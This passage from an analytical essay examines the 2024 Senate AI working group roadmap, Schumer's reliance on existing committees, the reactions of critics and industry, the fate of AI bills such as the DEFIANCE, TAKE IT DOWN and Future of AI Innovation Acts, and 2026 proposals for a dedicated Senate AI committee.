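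Schumer also needed Republican votes. Democrats and their allies held 51 of the 100 Senate seats in 2024, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, and Republicans controlled the House. "If anything is going to be accomplished, it has to be bipartisan," Schumer said in FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*, adding that the committees would do it. He also thought separate bills would be faster, and he said at the launch that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) wrote that the group hoped for several "base hits" that year, meaning single-issue bills that the president would sign.

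The argument about votes is stronger than the one about jurisdiction. If no committee covers AI as a whole, none has to write the rules that would apply to all of it, such as testing requirements for the most capable models. The senators urged committees to collaborate "closely and frequently" and to agree on definitions of key terms, but they put nobody in charge of making sure that they did.

### What they asked committees to do about risk

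Experts at the forums had proposed several ways to decide which AI systems need oversight. One was to regulate models above a certain size, measured by training computation or by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Another was to regulate by use, with stricter rules for a system that screens job applicants than for one that recommends films. The working group preferred rules based on a system's capabilities.

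Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins, praised this choice in *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024). She thought rules aimed at specific dangerous capabilities would leave most work in AI and biotechnology alone. But capabilities are harder to measure than computation, because a regulator has to test for them and the tests can miss things. The senators accepted this and suggested "proxy metrics" where testing falls short, which could bring back the computation thresholds they had wanted to avoid.

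The roadmap asked committees to specify what circumstances "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", but did not set such a requirement itself. In the meantime, it encouraged companies to test their own systems and hold back any that "cannot meet industry standards", without saying who would set those standards.

The roadmap was firmer about existing law. It said that consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI "consistently and effectively", and that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. It asked committees to make sure that regulators could get the information they need for enforcement and, if necessary, to impose case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses.

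The working group also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with roughly human-level abilities, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it is. It asked them for a way to decide when an AI system is so powerful that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons information. The roadmap's introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that brought the four senators together. The roadmap doesn't use the word "extinction", and Roll Call reported that it did not mention extinction risks.

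### The case that this was too little

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told a roundtable on the day of the launch that she had found few legislative proposals but "a lot of 'send to committee to consider'", according to The Hill. Schumer replied, "We're not kicking the ball down the road." He said committees had always been the next logical step.

Five days later, critics published the shadow report *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that contributed to it, counted 52 other organizations and advocates behind it. Friends of the Earth and its partners mainly objected to the delay. Between April 2023, when Schumer announced his plans, and May 2024, the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act and President Biden issued his executive order on AI, while the Senate, in their words, "went from one roadmap to another". They cited 206 studies and other resources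 on harms from AI, some of them years old, and concluded that senators already had enough evidence to legislate before the first forum met. They also said Schumer had not brought any AI bills to the floor.

Other critics thought the senators had compromised too early. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", whittled down by compromise. Miller and Hendrix collected her statement and one from Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, who compared the roadmap to a treadmill. His organization had already written a model bill that would prohibit algorithmic discrimination and require testing for bias before and after a system goes into use. The senators could have endorsed all or part of such a bill, but on bias they wrote only that they acknowledged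 "that some have concerns".

The complaint about time is convincing. The roadmap came out five months after the last forum, which left committees less than eight months before the Congress ended, with a national election in between. Kak and her colleague Sarah Myers West went further and said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". The shadow report's evidence for a motive includes more than $780,000 in campaign contributions to Schumer from the technology sector. The contributions are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that he meant to delay anything.

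Critics said less about how stronger rules would get enough votes to pass. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had briefed the working group, told Roll Call that the group probably could not have advanced specific legislation in an election year. She still thought the senators should have addressed AI in criminal justice and in apps that track women's health. Her criticism seems fair, because the senators did not need 60 votes to give more specific advice.

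### Support from industry and opponents of early regulation

Business groups were much happier. IBM's chief executive promised to "help bring this roadmap to life", and Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the focus on innovation. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted over 80 recommendations and noted that many matched the Chamber's own.

Some supporters specifically approved of the lack of rules. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that Europe had "plunged into a stringent regulatory regime" and that it now feared falling behind. She thought guidelines and incentives could address many concerns about AI without new regulation. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the senators had not proposed a single federal agency for AI. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center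 found even this roadmap too strict. He objected to the possible new export controls and to treating AI models like nuclear secrets.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought it telling that the roadmap's loudest supporters were "the ones who benefit the most from inaction". Some of them probably wanted inaction. But industry also backed several bills that later failed, including one to establish the government's AI testing body in law, so industry opposition can't fully explain what followed.

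### What happened to the bills

After the roadmap came out, Schumer called the committee chairs together and urged them to send bills to the full Senate. *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* lists subjects including deepfakes, explainability and "harmful bias".

The plan seemed to be working in the second half of July 2024. The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes, and the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved several AI bills. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, brought two of its bills on deepfakes in political advertising to the floor, but objections blocked them. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer counted at least five AI bills that had "seen some movement" in two weeks, but none of them became law that year.

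| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, a basis in law | Left committee; Republican holdouts kept it out of year-end bills |
| VET Act | Support auditing of AI systems | Left committee, then stalled |
| Two bills on election deepfakes | Limit or label deceptive AI in political advertising | Left committee; failed on the Senate floor |
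| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate; the House did not pass it |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Make platforms remove intimate images posted without consent | House Republicans dropped it from a spending bill |

The Future of AI Innovation Act had sponsors from both parties, Todd Young and Commerce chair Maria Cantwell. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee, saw it and similar bills as extensions of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee he proposed replacing its text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order, the AI Bill of Rights and anything like them. According to Axios, no other senator supported his amendment. Young said nobody had made a "substantive objection" to the bill, and offered to rename it if that would help. In June 2025 the Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the bill would have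 authorized, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Cruz could block the bill without having the votes to defeat it. A contested bill can take days of the Senate's time, so sponsors of small bills usually try, late in a Congress, to pass them without objection or attach them to must-pass legislation. Both methods let a few determined opponents stop a bill that most senators support.

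In December 2024, Schumer told the Senate that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans chose after the election to abandon more than a year of work. The election surely changed their incentives, since they would have the majority in January and could write their own bills. But Cruz had objected in committee months before the election, so he had no deal to abandon. Democrats had also lost time, because the Commerce Committee, which they ran, had to reschedule its vote on AI bills several times.

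Two must-pass bills remained. The annual defense act kept its AI provisions, which the law firm Mintz described as the first, and probably the only, ones passed by that Congress. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* emphasizes that they do little to regulate AI and mostly require the Pentagon to run pilot programs and adopt the technology. Some, however, are close to what the senators had recommended. For example, the act required a Pentagon council to identify AI models that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands and to develop ways of preventing unauthorized access. It also expanded the Pentagon's computing capacity for AI.

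House Republicans had agreed to a year-end spending bill that included the TAKE IT DOWN Act and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. They then replaced it with a version endorsed by President-elect Trump that contained neither, Axios reported. Cruz, a sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, asked the House to pass it separately, but it had to wait for the next Congress.

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The working group had supported "consideration" of such a law. Congress partly acted on another recommendation in December 2025, when the annual defense act required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The larger requests, for a risk regime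 and liability standards, did not lead to a general federal law.

### Whether the committees were the obstacle

The bills in the table failed on the Senate floor, in the House or in negotiations over year-end legislation, not in committee. A single large AI law would have had to get through the same stages, and it would have given opponents more to object to.

Some critics of Schumer had long said that the problem was getting bills to a floor vote. Demand Progress (2025) and a dozen other groups reminded him that two bills to restrain the large technology platforms had cleared the Judiciary Committee by 16–6 and 20–2 in early 2022, when he was majority leader. He brought neither to the floor, saying he was not confident that they would pass. The groups argued that technology companies tend to lose when senators have to vote in public. Their best example is from July 2025, when the Senate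 voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote shows that senators would not stop states from regulating AI, but not that 60 of them would agree on a federal rule.

Party control and the president's position also explain much of the difference in the bills' outcomes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act went through the same committee system as the others, but it had a Republican lead sponsor and Trump's support, and it passed a Republican Congress. The AI Safety Institute bill also had sponsors from both parties, but Cruz associated it with Biden.

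Relying on committees probably did more harm to the broad rules. None of the bills in the table would have required companies to test powerful models before release, or settled who is liable when an AI product causes harm. Several committees can claim these subjects, but none is obliged to act on them. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had attended the forum on innovation, warned in May 2024 that committee work was "slow and diffuse". She said the real test would be whether the four senators helped deliver the guardrails. The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, also worried that deferring to committees could delay laws until they came too late to work.

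### Proposals for a dedicated AI committee

By late 2026 several Democratic senators had concluded that the Senate needed a new body for AI. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes one version, a select committee on AI that would work alongside the standing committees and have members and leaders from both parties. It would start work with the next Congress in January 2027. It would hold hearings, could subpoena companies for testimony and documents, and would then recommend legislation.

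After Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, AI became an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat and the main sponsor of the VET Act, wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He wanted the next leader to have a "day-one plan" for regulation and suggested a select committee with the resources to keep up with the technology. Like Gallego, he saw such a committee as a complement to the existing ones.

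Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of senators and representatives, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also proposed moving existing bipartisan bills quickly and strengthening oversight by standing committees. His proposed laws included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. In *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026), he said, "The Senate moves like a glacier," and called for new procedures so that companies' opposition could not hold up bills indefinitely.

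A select committee like Gallego's could hold public sessions and demand evidence, which would fix two weaknesses of the 2023 forums. It would also make somebody responsible for the rules that fall between committees. But it would mainly produce recommendations, which the Senate has had since May 2024. Van Hollen's joint committee might have helped more with the House, where the DEFIANCE Act stalled. His procedural changes targeted what had stopped the 2024 bills more directly, but they would have been harder to pass in the Senate than a new committee.

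Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen by secret ballot on 1 December, so he will be majority leader when the new Congress meets (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Before the vote, his spokesperson told Newsweek that he had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. Senate Democrats were preparing "comprehensive legislation" on risks to national security, workers and consumers. In 2024 Schumer had ruled out waiting for one comprehensive plan. The spokesperson's statement, as Newsweek quotes it, still gives the committee chairs a central part and does not mention a new committee.

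In September 2026, Schumer asked for another classified briefing for all senators, this time on the administration's testing of AI models, its limits on technology transfers to China, and its preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) forecasts many bills on AI systems and data centers. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Hickenlooper thought the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, five more than in 2024 but four short of the 60 needed to end debate. Trump can also veto whatever passes.
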